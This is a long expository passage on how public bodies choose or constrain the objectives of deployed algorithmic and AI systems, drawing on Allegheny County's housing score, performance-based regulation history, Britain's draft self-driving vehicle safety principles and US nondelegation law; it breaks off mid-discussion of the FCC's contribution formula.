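# Democratic selection of objective functions for deployed AI systems

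## What an objective function is and who can set one

An objective function, or objective for short, is the quantity that designers build or train an AI system to maximize or minimize. For example, a route planner minimizes travel time, and a video site's recommender may maximize hours watched. When a system serves or affects the public, the choice of quantity can determine which family moves up a housing list or how long a self-driving car waits at a junction. Democratic selection of objective functions means that bodies answerable to citizens, such as legislatures and government agencies, make this choice or set bounds on it, instead of leaving it entirely to the companies and engineers who build the system. Legislators state their aims in words, so somebody has to translate those aims into a quantity that engineers can use.

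Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) call this translation objective design in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, and illustrate a bad objective with a car whose engineers encode safe driving as always ceding the right of way. At a busy intersection there is nearly always someone to cede to, so the car never makes its turn. The car has not malfunctioned; the engineers gave no value to arriving. To fix this, they must decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, which the instruction "drive safely" does not specify.

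### The formula and its parts

Many objectives fit one short formula:

maximize w₁y₁(a) + w₂y₂(a) + … + wₙyₙ(a)

subject to cⱼ(a) ≤ bⱼ for every limit j

Here *a* is an action the system can take, and each *y* is a measurable outcome. Each *w* is a weight that sets how much one aim counts relative to the others. Each *c* is a quantity that must not exceed its limit *b*.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has ranked homeless people for housing in roughly this way since 2020. In the current version, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes in *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the symbols stand for the following:

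- *a* is a choice of which households get the units now vacant.
- The *y*s are predicted harms over the next 12 months if those households stay unhoused: a psychiatric inpatient stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, or another spell of homelessness.
- The *w*s are one half for homelessness and one sixth for each of the other harms.
- The limits include the number of vacant units, and the rule that units reserved for veterans, families or young adults go only to them.

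The county gives each household a score from 1 to 10 and offers vacancies from the top of the list. When every household takes one unit, this produces much the same result as solving an optimization problem would.

The weights are applied as points. A person in the top band of predicted risk gets 15 points for homelessness and 5 for each other harm, while a person in a low band gets 3 for homelessness and 1 for each other harm. Someone in the top band for homelessness and a low band for jail, emergency room visits and psychiatric stays therefore scores 18, the same as someone in a low band for homelessness and the top band for the other three. Until an update in 2025, homelessness had no weight, so the second person would have scored far higher.

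That update changed who gets priority for housing. Men in the county's data face a 38% risk of homelessness within a year, and women 26%. Among single applicants with the top score, the share who are women falls from 30% under the old weights to 23% under the new ones. Among high-scoring families, the share headed by women falls from 83% to 71%. The department concluded that the update does not substantially shift the allocation of housing, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. The department explains why it added homelessness to the score, but not why homelessness should count for half rather than, say, a third.

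Every *y* in this formula is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. The county cares about harm, which it measures by counting bookings and hospital visits. To check these proxies, it looked at deaths, which it had not trained the model to predict. People the model placed in the top tenth for risk were about twice as likely as the rest to die within a year. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services took this as a sign that the outcomes are "a good proxy for harm" in *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Not every proxy passes such a test. Shen and colleagues point to health systems that use the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they are. Minority patients with poorer access to care cost less, so they look healthier than they are.

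A side constraint is a limit that the system must respect no matter how much it would gain by crossing it. Kloumann and Tygert (2020) argue in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that constraints can matter more than the sum they restrict, and the housing list is an example. In 2019, about 800 units became available in Allegheny County for more than 2,000 assessed households, so no choice of weights could have housed more than about 40% of them.

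Some constraints limit what information a system may use. The county's FAQ describes a model that uses age and gender "but not race". In the methodology report, however, the department lists race among 30 candidate demographic inputs, and each component model kept at least 25 of them. An outsider cannot tell from the two documents whether the limit on race exists.

### Purpose, objective, training signal and metric

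When people talk about the "goal" of a system like this one, they may mean any of four things.

A statutory purpose is a goal that legislators state in words before anyone turns it into a quantity. Congress listed four purposes, without assigning them weights, for the federal program behind much of this housing in the U.S. Code under *§ 11381. Purposes*: to promote commitment to ending homelessness, to fund quick rehousing while minimizing trauma, to improve access to mainstream programs, and to "optimize self-sufficiency".

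The objective is what the engineers receive or write for themselves, here the weighted sum of four predicted harms. It already departs from the purpose, because it ranks people by how likely they are to come to harm without housing, not by how much housing would help them. The department cites evidence that its housing programs nearly eliminate the risk of future homelessness, so the two rankings should be close for that term. For jail and hospital, it is more of an assumption that people at higher risk would benefit more from housing.

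The training signal is the feedback from which the model learns. For 18,008 past assessments, county records show whether the person was booked into jail or became homeless again within 12 months, and the software fits its predictions to those records. For the two medical outcomes, it learns from a smaller set, because the county can observe them only for people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance program. The analysts excluded everyone who had received housing, so that a prediction would mean "risk if not housed". They then gave more weight to the remaining people who resembled those they had excluded.

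The metric is the number someone uses to judge the results afterwards. The department prefers precision, the share of prioritized households that would suffer the harm without help. It also reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random person who suffered the harm above a random person who did not. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5.

Confusing these has practical consequences. Before the update, a program whose first statutory purpose concerns ending homelessness chose people using a county score that predicted homelessness in the coming year barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54. The modeling was adequate, since the same tool predicted jail bookings with an AUC of 0.73, but nobody had included homelessness in the objective. After the update added it, the AUC for homelessness rose to 0.68, while the AUCs for jail and emergency rooms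 fell by 0.01 or 0.02.

The European Commission draws part of this distinction in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain who falls under the EU's AI Act. The Commission treats a system's objectives as internal to the system, and its intended purpose as the use the provider has in mind. For example, an office assistant's objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department do its work. Whether it helps also depends on the documents, the instructions for use and the workflow around it, so a regulator who checks only the objective will miss much of what goes wrong.

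### Systems without a single formula

The Commission also distinguishes explicit objectives, which a developer encodes directly, from implicit ones, which an observer can only infer from the system's behavior or its underlying assumptions. A scoring rule has an explicit objective, so anyone with the document can find the weight on jail bookings and argue that it should be smaller.

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has no such line to amend. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes how developers train these models. They first train the model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, then train it further on examples of instructions with good answers. Next, human raters compare alternative answers to the same request, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Increasingly, another model does part of this work, following written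 principles. In the later stages, developers work from a specification, which describes in ordinary language how they want the model to behave: be helpful, avoid harmful language, refuse illegal requests.

Each stage has its own formula, but none of them defines good conduct. Chalkidis notes that developers rely on human feedback because nobody can formalize such an objective for language. Shen and colleagues observe that models with the same next-word objective still behave differently depending on the mix of beliefs in their training text. A legislature could therefore fix the next-word formula in statute and settle almost nothing about how a chatbot answers a teenager in distress. To influence that answer, it would have to set the specification, the instructions to raters or the tests that a finished model must pass.

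At present the developers control all of these. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation of six model families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, up to September 2025. All the developers aimed at some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they were often unclear about who had chosen those aims. They also rarely specified which aim should give way when two conflict, which is what the weights in the formula would determine.

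### Routes to an objective

A public body can reach an objective in four main ways, which differ in how much of the formula it must write itself.

The most direct way to set an objective is to write it into law or a binding public rule. Northern Ireland's public housing authority, the Housing Executive, ranks applicants for social housing by published points. BBC News, in *Intimidation victims will not receive priority housing points*, reported that applicants could receive 70 points for homelessness and 200 for intimidation. The communities minister, Gordon Lyons, decided to remove the intimidation points. According to his Department for Communities, victims of violence will face the same criteria whatever the cause. The system involves no machine learning, but it shows that citizens can read a legislated weight and that a named politician answers for changing it.

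A performance standard sets the result a regulated party must reach and lets that party choose how. Among Allegheny applicants scoring 8 to 10, 56% would become homeless without help, compared with 41% under the older version of the scoring tool. A state could require this share to be at least 50% and let each county find its own weights. The regulator doesn't need access to the formula, so this approach can also work for language models. The regulator does need a metric that tracks the intended purpose, and Shen and colleagues list measuring how well the two match among the problems that still need technical work.

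Prohibition requires less of the public body, which only names an objective that nobody may pursue or a means that nobody may use, and leaves the developer to choose within those limits. The EU does this in the AI Act's list of banned practices, which has applied since February 2025. Kloumann and Tygert favor this approach where people disagree or act in bad faith, because setting boundaries can be more robust than optimizing. They make an exception for cases where too many people push at the boundaries.

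Finally, a government can set an objective through a purchasing contract or the conditions on a grant. Shen and colleagues studied two checklists for public buyers of AI, one from the Canadian government and one from the World Economic Forum. The Forum advises buyers to describe their problem clearly and leave the details of the solution to the supplier. This is sensible advice about technology, but engineers still have to turn the problem statement into precise terms, and a buyer who specifies nothing more lets the supplier decide how much weight each aim gets. Software can narrow the choice by computing a Pareto front, the set of options in which no aim can improve without another getting worse. Optimization does not determine which of those options to pick, because that choice depends on whose interests should count and by how much.

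### The actors

In American homelessness policy, Congress set only the four purposes. Regulations from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), *Continuum of Care Program* (2019), call for a standardized assessment tool but don't prescribe a formula. HUD's *Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness and Other Vulnerable Homeless Persons* (2016) encouraged local bodies to favor people with long histories of homelessness and the most severe service needs. It defined severe needs partly by heavy use of emergency rooms, jails and psychiatric facilities, which closely resembles the three outcomes that Allegheny County first used. HUD dropped that guidance in November 2025 with its *Withdrawal of Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness* (2025). Ahead of its 2026 funding round, HUD stressed self-sufficiency instead and said that "housing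 first", the policy of housing people without preconditions such as sobriety, had failed. An agency can thus change the weights substantially while the four purposes stay the same.

Courts can stop such a move. The county association NACo reported in *HUD releases funding opportunity for Continuum of Care Program* that on August 7, 2026, a federal judge ruled that HUD had acted unlawfully by including a $1.3 billion set-aside in that year's funding notice. The judge struck down HUD's terms and left it to issue new ones.

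The deployer is the public body or company that uses a system on the public, and the vendor is the company or institution that builds it and can usually still change it. Allegheny County deploys a housing score, and its staff make the final decision on each referral. A university team built the score under an agreement that began with a 2014 call for proposals. The county had requested decision support tools for human services in general, and the team began to study a housing model only in 2017, so the call for proposals cannot have settled which harms to count. County staff now maintain and update the model, so the county is both deployer and vendor. A city that rents a commercial chatbot has less control because only the company can retrain the model.

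As for the public, HUD's rules reserve at least one seat on each local homelessness board for someone who is or has been homeless. Allegheny County also held five focus groups with homeless clients in early 2020, before launching the score. Participants worried about missing and inaccurate records. The last meeting on the department's published list of consultations took place in May 2020, five years before its staff gave homelessness half the weight.

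## Performance standards, from building codes to self-driving cars

An early performance standard appears in the Code of Hammurabi, a set of Babylonian laws nearly 4,000 years old, which required builders to "make the walls solid" and left the method to them (Coglianese and Nash, *Performance-Based Regulation*, 2003). Modern regulators have set performance standards for smokestacks, meat plants, houses and nuclear reactors. Their experience is a useful guide to how such standards might work for AI.

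### Results, means and management

A performance standard specifies only the result, while a design standard specifies the means, such as a material, part or procedure. Many rules combine the two. For example, the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates American trains, requires passenger cars to have sections that absorb some of the impact of a crash, and sets how much they must absorb in tests.

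A pollution limit so tight that only one filter on the market can meet it gives firms no more freedom than an order to buy that filter. The White House budget office considers it misleading to call such a rule a performance standard, as Lori Bennear and Cary Coglianese point out in *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review.

Regulators can also require a management process. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's work into three stages: planning, acting and producing outputs. Design standards apply to the acting stage, and performance standards apply to the outputs. Management-based rules apply to the planning stage and require a firm to study its own risks and write procedures to control them.

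The US Department of Agriculture adopted a rule of this kind for meat and poultry plants in 1996, after an E. coli outbreak at a burger chain killed four children. Inspectors had relied on sight and smell to check carcasses, which are poor ways to detect bacteria. Under the new rule, each plant lists the hazards at every stage of processing and picks the points where it can control them. It sets its own limit for each point and keeps records for inspectors to review.

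Coglianese and Lazer say the choice among the three types depends on how easily the government can measure the result and how similar the regulated firms are. If the result is easy to measure, a performance standard can work. If the firms are alike and their technology is stable, the government can find a good method and require it. Management-based rules make the most sense when neither is true. Chatbots seem to fit the last case, since their developers change methods often and many possible harms are hard to count from outside.

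The obvious weakness of this approach is that a firm can write a good plan and not follow it. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to carry out those plans.

### The American preference for performance standards

In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, May (2004) traces the American push for more flexible rules to the Carter administration in the late 1970s. Critics complained that detailed rules were unreasonable and expensive. In a 1998 survey by a homebuilders' association, members blamed unnecessary regulation, delays and fees for 10% of the cost of a typical new home.

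In 1993, President Clinton ordered federal agencies, in Executive Order 12866, to "specify performance objectives, rather than specifying the behavior or manner of compliance" wherever feasible. President Bush kept the order, and President Obama repeated the requirement in his 2011 order on regulation.

The argument for this preference is that firms usually know their own operations better than the government does. If they can choose the method, they can find the cheapest one and adopt new technology without waiting for the regulator to rewrite the rule. But a small firm may not be able to afford to search for the cheapest method and may prefer instructions. Governments and trade associations sometimes publish codes of practice to help such firms, but these can turn into the detailed rules that the performance standard was meant to replace.

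There is little evidence about which effect is larger. When Coglianese and Nash summarized a 2002 workshop of officials and researchers, they searched the literature and asked colleagues around the world for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other rules, but found none. Bennear and Coglianese, writing in The Regulatory Review after the 2011 order, still knew of no study that compared the costs and benefits of uniform performance standards and design standards for the same problem. Presidents had thus told agencies to prefer performance standards without evidence that these standards generally work better.

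### How performance standards differ

Evidence is lacking partly because the term covers very different rules. Coglianese (2017) sorts them along six dimensions in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. Many of the examples below come from his earlier work with Nash.

- **How specific the required result is.** A railroad might have to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, or keep them at least three feet from the track.
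- **How close the result is to the regulator's goal.** A rule could require airlines to prevent injuries from crashes, or only require aircraft to have enough engine power to climb quickly. The second rule leaves less freedom and covers less of the goal.
- **How the regulator determines performance.** An instrument can measure what leaves a smokestack, but engineers have to predict how a building would behave in a fire.
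- **How the regulator chose the level.** It may start from the risk it considers acceptable, or from what known technology can achieve.
- **Who has to comply.** A large manufacturer can hire engineers to find its own solution more easily than a small workshop can.
- **Who has to prove compliance.** The firm may have to show that it meets the standard, or the regulator may have to show that it doesn't.

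The rule suggested earlier for Allegheny County, that at least half of prioritized applicants must be people who would otherwise become homeless, shows why the third dimension matters. The figure is precise, but once the county has housed someone, nobody can observe whether that person would have become homeless otherwise. A state inspector would have to rely on a prediction, probably from the county's own model.

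### Conditions for success

Coglianese argues in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* that performance standards depend on the government's ability to specify, measure and monitor performance. The result must therefore be measurable, the measure must match the standard's purpose, and someone must check that the standard is met.

Meat inspection shows how a lack of data can limit a performance standard. Regulators had enough research on Salmonella to set enforceable limits for different types of food. They lacked comparable data for E. coli, even though E. coli had prompted the reform. According to May, inspectors therefore checked that plants were testing for E. coli but did not require a particular result.

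Even an accurate measure can miss part of the purpose. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not easily open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults couldn't easily open the containers either, and some left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to also require that adults be able to open them. The first test for air bags used crash dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed it created extra risks for children and smaller adults. In terms of the earlier formula, regulators had included one outcome they cared about and left out another.

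Finally, a standard does little if nobody checks compliance. Volkswagen, for example, evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. Monitoring can be expensive, especially when pollution comes from hundreds of thousands of pipes and smokestacks. Coglianese acknowledges that any type of regulation can suffer from fraud or narrow goals, but thinks the freedom performance standards give firms may make some of these problems worse.

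### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's building reform shows what can happen when these conditions fail together. A 1986 review found the old building controls inefficient and costly. The Building Act 1991 replaced them with broad objectives: protecting health, safety and the environment, preventing the spread of fire, giving disabled people access, protecting neighboring property, and saving energy. Builders could choose their own methods if the results met the code.

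The reform also let developers have a building certified by a private certifier instead of the local council, and the council had to accept the private certificate. The Act didn't require inspections during construction. It gave owners no specific legal protection against defects, on the theory that buyers should look after themselves.

In the mid-1990s, water began to damage condominiums and expensive houses with some types of seamless exterior cladding. Nobody knew how many buildings were affected, but May cites estimates of up to 18,000 homes and many apartment buildings, particularly around Auckland.

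Bennear and Coglianese write in The Regulatory Review that the code covered durability and stability but not weatherproofing, so builders could use cheaper materials that let in rain. May's account is more complicated. An investigation known as the Hunn report found that the code had no objective for providing shelter and too little detail on keeping out moisture, which suggests that the drafters had addressed moisture but hadn't said enough for anyone to enforce the requirement. The report also found no approved method for making a building weathertight and no adequate system for certifying products such as cladding.

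The people doing the checks often could not fill these gaps. Private certifiers were poorly trained, and councils could not judge how well unfamiliar cladding would perform. Some councils also avoided strict enforcement because they wanted development. May describes a "race to the bottom" in approval standards, because builders could choose where to build and who would certify the work.

The costs reached well beyond the owners of the damaged homes. Several large builders in the Auckland area went into receivership because of expected repair bills. Certifiers could not operate without insurance, so when insurers stopped covering them, many had to stop work, including the second-largest firm in Auckland. Owners sued local councils, and one council agreed to a substantial settlement. The government set up a mediation service for claims and introduced a bill in 2003 to revise the Act.

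May thinks the old rules would not have prevented the leaks but would probably have kept them from becoming a crisis. Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar problems with cladding under more detailed codes. Vancouver's authorities suspended use of the cladding method until Canada updated its requirements, and American code writers revised their rules. These places differed from New Zealand in other ways, so the comparison can't settle whether the old rules would have helped. But it supports the conclusion of both New Zealand investigations that the performance-based approach should stay and that the problem was how officials and builders had put it into practice.

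### When the result is too rare to measure

Owners in New Zealand could at least see the rot in their buildings. A nuclear regulator mainly wants to prevent accidents that almost never happen, so it cannot wait for accidents to show whether a plant is safe.

If accidents happen at random, with an average of one every N years of reactor operation, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−T/N), which falls below 5% once T exceeds about three times N. To be 95% confident that accidents happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, a regulator would therefore need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. The 103 commercial plants that May counted in the United States would take about 290 years to accumulate that many.

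The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore uses observable indicators, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns, safety systems that are out of service, and releases of radioactive material. It combines these with management-based regulation by inspecting how operators find and fix problems, which took about 5,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor plant. When the commission moved its oversight toward the largest estimated risks in 2000, 60% of the staff who answered questions from congressional auditors expected the change to reduce safety margins.

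Regulators can also ask for a prediction, such as a probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the ways a plant could fail, estimate how likely each one is, and rank them by likelihood and consequences. Coglianese and Nash report that workshop participants valued such tools but worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms choose data and assumptions that make their own plans look safe. Fewer people can challenge a decision when it rests on a complex model, and officials may have to rely on outside experts or accept the firm's own analysis.

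Even a perfect prediction would not settle how much risk is acceptable, and officials are reluctant to decide that. May cites a survey of American officials involved in writing building codes, only 20% of whom were comfortable putting a number on acceptable loss of life. Officials can avoid giving a number by writing the standard in words, but then someone else must decide what it requires.

### Britain's standard for self-driving cars

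Self-driving cars fall between smokestacks and reactors because minor collisions are common enough to count but deaths are rare. Britain's Parliament addressed them in the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on May 20, 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Under the Act, the government can authorize a vehicle to drive itself only if it finds that the vehicle can do so "safely and legally". The transport secretary must prepare a statement of safety principles and pay particular regard to it when making that decision.

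Parliament set two aims for the statement. Authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains.

The history of this wording appears in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which contains the draft statement. The Law Commissions, official bodies that recommend legal reforms, reviewed self-driving vehicles for four years and considered three standards. A self-driving vehicle would have to:

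1. match the safety of a competent and careful person at the wheel
2. match someone who causes no accidents through their own fault
3. beat the average driver on overall safety

The average driver is the easiest of these standards to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and a driver who never causes an accident is the hardest, at least if the standard is taken literally. Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. In January 2022, the Commissions recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a standard.

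The government of the time then proposed the "competent and careful" standard, which 56% of consultation respondents supported and 39% opposed. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions. Parliament left ministers to resolve some of this disagreement, because the Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" careful and competent driving. In June 2026, the department proposed the lowest level that this wording permits.

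Parliament therefore set a minimum and two broad aims, while the minister writes the principles. The Department for Transport did present its consultation to both Houses as a command paper, a formal type of government document, according to its *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*.

### The ten draft principles

Under the draft statement, self-driving vehicles should:

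1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users
2. maintain control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
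8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the place where they will operate

The last principle also requires a company that compares its cars with human drivers to use data from comparable places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Otherwise, the company could pass by comparing its cars with bad drivers or with drivers on more dangerous roads.

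Some of these principles, such as staying within the limits of the design, resemble side constraints. Others describe outcomes that can conflict, and the draft gives no weights for them. Engineers and the officials who authorize the vehicle will have to decide, for example, how much extra risk to motorcyclists would be "disproportionate" if pedestrians became much safer.

The principles also do not explicitly require a car to make progress. The car in the earlier example, which always gives way and never makes its turn, could comply with most of them, though officials might conclude that a competent driver would eventually make it. This is already a practical issue. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, the transport journalist Christian Wolmar (2026) describes overtaking a test vehicle that had stopped in a one-way street, apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked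 was an obstacle.

### Why the draft describes behavior

Some people suggested a numerical standard instead, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest few percent of drivers. The department rejected this mainly because it must authorize a vehicle before there is much evidence from the road. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon. Police collision records are also unreliable in some areas, and safety varies by type of road, which makes it hard to choose a fair benchmark.

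Research by the US robotaxi company Waymo, which the department cites, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and reports 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. A large fleet can produce useful accident statistics. By the arithmetic used above for reactors, however, even a perfect record over that distance would show only that a given type of crash happens less than once in about 19 million miles. That would not be enough to show that deaths are rarer than with human drivers, because people in both Britain and the United States drive several times 19 million miles for each road death.

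The department also notes that Waymo's results are mostly comparisons with average drivers, come from one company, and do not cover British roads. They cannot show directly that other vehicles would match a careful and competent driver in Britain.

Behavior is easier to test in advance than accident rates. Officials can use simulations, test tracks and supervised drives to see how a vehicle handles a hazard or a cyclist. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt its examiners' framework to self-driving vehicles. Members of the public at workshops held for the department also tended to describe good driving as a set of behaviors rather than an accident rate.

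The drawback of this choice is that it uses behavior as a proxy for safety. The department expects that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively make the roads safer. This is plausible, but a machine can fail in ways that a human examiner would not think to test, and the department says that self-driving vehicles may introduce different risks. The Act adds a later check by requiring the minister to assess the performance of authorized vehicles and publish a report every year. A rise in crashes among vehicles that passed the behavioral tests would show that the proxy is wrong.

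Britain's system uses more than one type of regulation. The safety principles are loosely specified performance standards. A draft United Nations regulation, which the department wants Britain to align with, would also require manufacturers to run a safety management system and present a structured argument, called a safety case, that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk.

### Objections and the government's replies

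Before drafting the principles, the Department for Transport asked for evidence in the summer of 2025 and received 80 responses. Its second *Automated vehicles* document (2026) summarizes the responses, which came from 15 individuals and 65 organizations, including 11 safety and road user groups, nine insurers and seven vehicle or technology developers. No disability group or university responded. The department also held six workshops in three places, where it heard from people who would be unlikely to answer a technical consultation.

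Many critics think the standard is too low. Some respondents argued that the public expects more of an automated system than of a person, as it does with trains and aircraft. CIHT (2026), a professional body for transport and highways, argued in August that self-driving vehicles should do more than match careful and competent drivers. The department replies that this standard is already higher than average driving, and that a stricter one would depart from the draft UN regulation and delay vehicles that could prevent injuries. The argument about delay depends on evidence that the vehicles are safer. If they are, a stricter test could lead to avoidable deaths while companies work to pass it, but otherwise the delay is useful.

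The department also argues that nobody has defined a standard higher than careful and competent. This argument is weak, because the department found that "no clear definition" of careful and competent driving had emerged. A higher standard can be specific. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training program for driving examiners, and a workshop participant in Britain suggested using the advanced driving test.

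Vagueness is a problem even for supporters of the draft. Workshop participants often found "careful and competent" ambiguous, although they viewed it more favorably once they learned that it meant better than average. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the industry association ITS UK, calls the draft a sensible foundation but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. The department answers that the ten principles describe the behaviors, and that it will consult separately on the details of authorization. Much of the standard's content will therefore depend on documents that officials have not yet written.

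Other respondents objected to relying on manufacturers' own safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, and compared this unfavorably with how governments license human drivers and regulate medicines. The department can point to powers in the Act to demand data, impose penalties and investigate incidents independently. Given New Zealand's experience with its building code, this objection may be the most important. Officials there could have clarified the code, but they had too few competent people checking whether buildings met it.

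### Since the consultation closed

The consultation closed on September 9, 2026. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published a response or a final statement, so the ten principles remain a draft.

Companies have meanwhile started with human drivers on board. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Wayve's cars on Uber operate under private hire licenses, which require a human driver. The government opened a permit route for driverless passenger services in May, but nobody had used it by early September.

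In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee, whose members are elected, questioned in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) whether safety results from American cities would apply to London's complex streets. It also raised concerns that are mostly missing from the ten draft principles. For example, hesitant vehicles could delay buses, and the vehicles on trial are not wheelchair accessible. The principles protect disabled people as road users but do not require that they be able to ride in the vehicles.

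Under the permit system, the national government grants permission for a driverless passenger service, but Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must consent. It may consider local policies, so it can weigh congestion and access even if the national safety standard does not. The committee wants the government to transfer the permit power entirely to Transport for London. The authority has promised guidance on how it will use its power of consent but has not given a publication date.

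## Turning a statute into an objective function

American agencies often have to fill gaps like those in Britain's draft safety principles, and the Constitution limits how much of this work Congress can leave to them. One argument is that algorithms make it easy to stay within that limit, because building one requires first stating a precise goal.

### The case for delegating to algorithms

The Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot hand that power over, but it can let an agency work out the details of a law if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, asked whether an agency could then leave decisions to machine learning. They concluded that it could, and their argument has four steps:

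1. Congress may delegate power if it supplies an intelligible principle.
2. An intelligible principle is a goal that the agency's actions must serve, or in mathematical terms "a type of objective function".
3. Machine learning cannot run without an objective function.
4. Delegation to a machine-learning system therefore passes the test.

They also point out that courts have upheld statutes whose only instruction to agencies is to act in the "public interest". They reason that if a goal that vague is enough, a precise and measurable one must be too. A shorter version of the argument in Oxford Law Blogs (2017) concludes that objective functions "will certainly satisfy" the test.

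One of Coglianese and Lehr's examples is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Programmers would write several possible rules and simulate how employers respond to each, assuming that employers maximize profit. The software would then pick the rule whose effects score highest on an objective that OSHA had set. They acknowledge that rules involve "complex normative judgments", which is why officials would still have to write the candidate rules and the objective.

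Courts are stricter when Congress gives lawmaking power to private parties. The Supreme Court in 1936 called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form". Coglianese and Lehr think an algorithm is different because it has no interests of its own and officials can reject its results or switch it off. They compare it to a thermometer that a food regulator uses to decide how to store fish.

### Testing the premises

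The claim that Congress may delegate is well supported. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax" and notes that the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935.

It is less accurate to call an intelligible principle a goal. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court decision that the comment discusses, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that courts look for both a general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. An objective can express the policy, but the boundaries are side constraints, and a system could have a clear objective without them. Courts also ask whether judges and the public can tell if the agency has followed the law, and a formula helps with that only if the agency publishes it.

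Machine learning needs a precise objective, but often not the kind this argument requires. Coglianese and Lehr imagine a pipeline regulator with a system that forecasts accidents and automatically shuts down dangerous sections. Engineers would train such a system to forecast accurately, but that objective doesn't determine how much risk justifies cutting off a town's gas. Someone has to choose that threshold, and that choice is the policy decision. A language model's objective of predicting the next word is even further from a policy decision.

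The main objection is that the goal must come from Congress. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to supply an intelligible principle, and an agency cannot make up for a missing one by being precise. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court similarly held that an agency cannot cure an unlawful delegation by reading its own power narrowly.

Coglianese and Lehr partly avoid this problem by starting with a statute that expressly authorizes the use of algorithms, and they presume that Congress would then give the algorithm a goal. But they concede that an agency is more likely to adopt an algorithm under a statute whose drafters never considered one. In that case the agency writes the objective, and it may settle conflicts that Congress left open. Allegheny County did this when it gave homelessness half the weight in its housing score. A weight of one third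 would have been just as precise and consistent with the federal statute.

Coglianese and Lehr are probably still right that most such systems would survive a nondelegation challenge, because the original statute's vague wording is usually enough. But if that wording is enough, the algorithm's precision adds nothing to the legal argument, and it is not evidence that elected legislators chose the weights.

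### What the courts have changed since 2017

Coglianese and Lehr also relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. They found it hard to see how a court could call the use of machine learning unreasonable, though they warned that the doctrine might change. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and judges then check that the agency stays within its limits and gives reasons for its actions.

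An agency must therefore show that Congress gave it the discretion to choose its weights. It is no longer enough that the weights reflect one reasonable reading of an unclear phrase.

The end of *Chevron* also weakened one way to involve senior officials in choosing the objective. Before she became a justice, Kagan and David Barron had proposed that courts defer more to interpretations that an agency's leaders personally adopt. Coglianese and Lehr suggested that courts following this approach might scrutinize a system more closely if only junior staff had specified its objective. Courts can no longer use *Chevron* deference to reward agencies for involving their leaders.

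*Consumers' Research* concerned a fee that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges phone companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress had said only that the contributions should be "sufficient". The FCC turned this word into a formula:

contribution rate = the fund's projected expenses ÷ the companies' projected revenue

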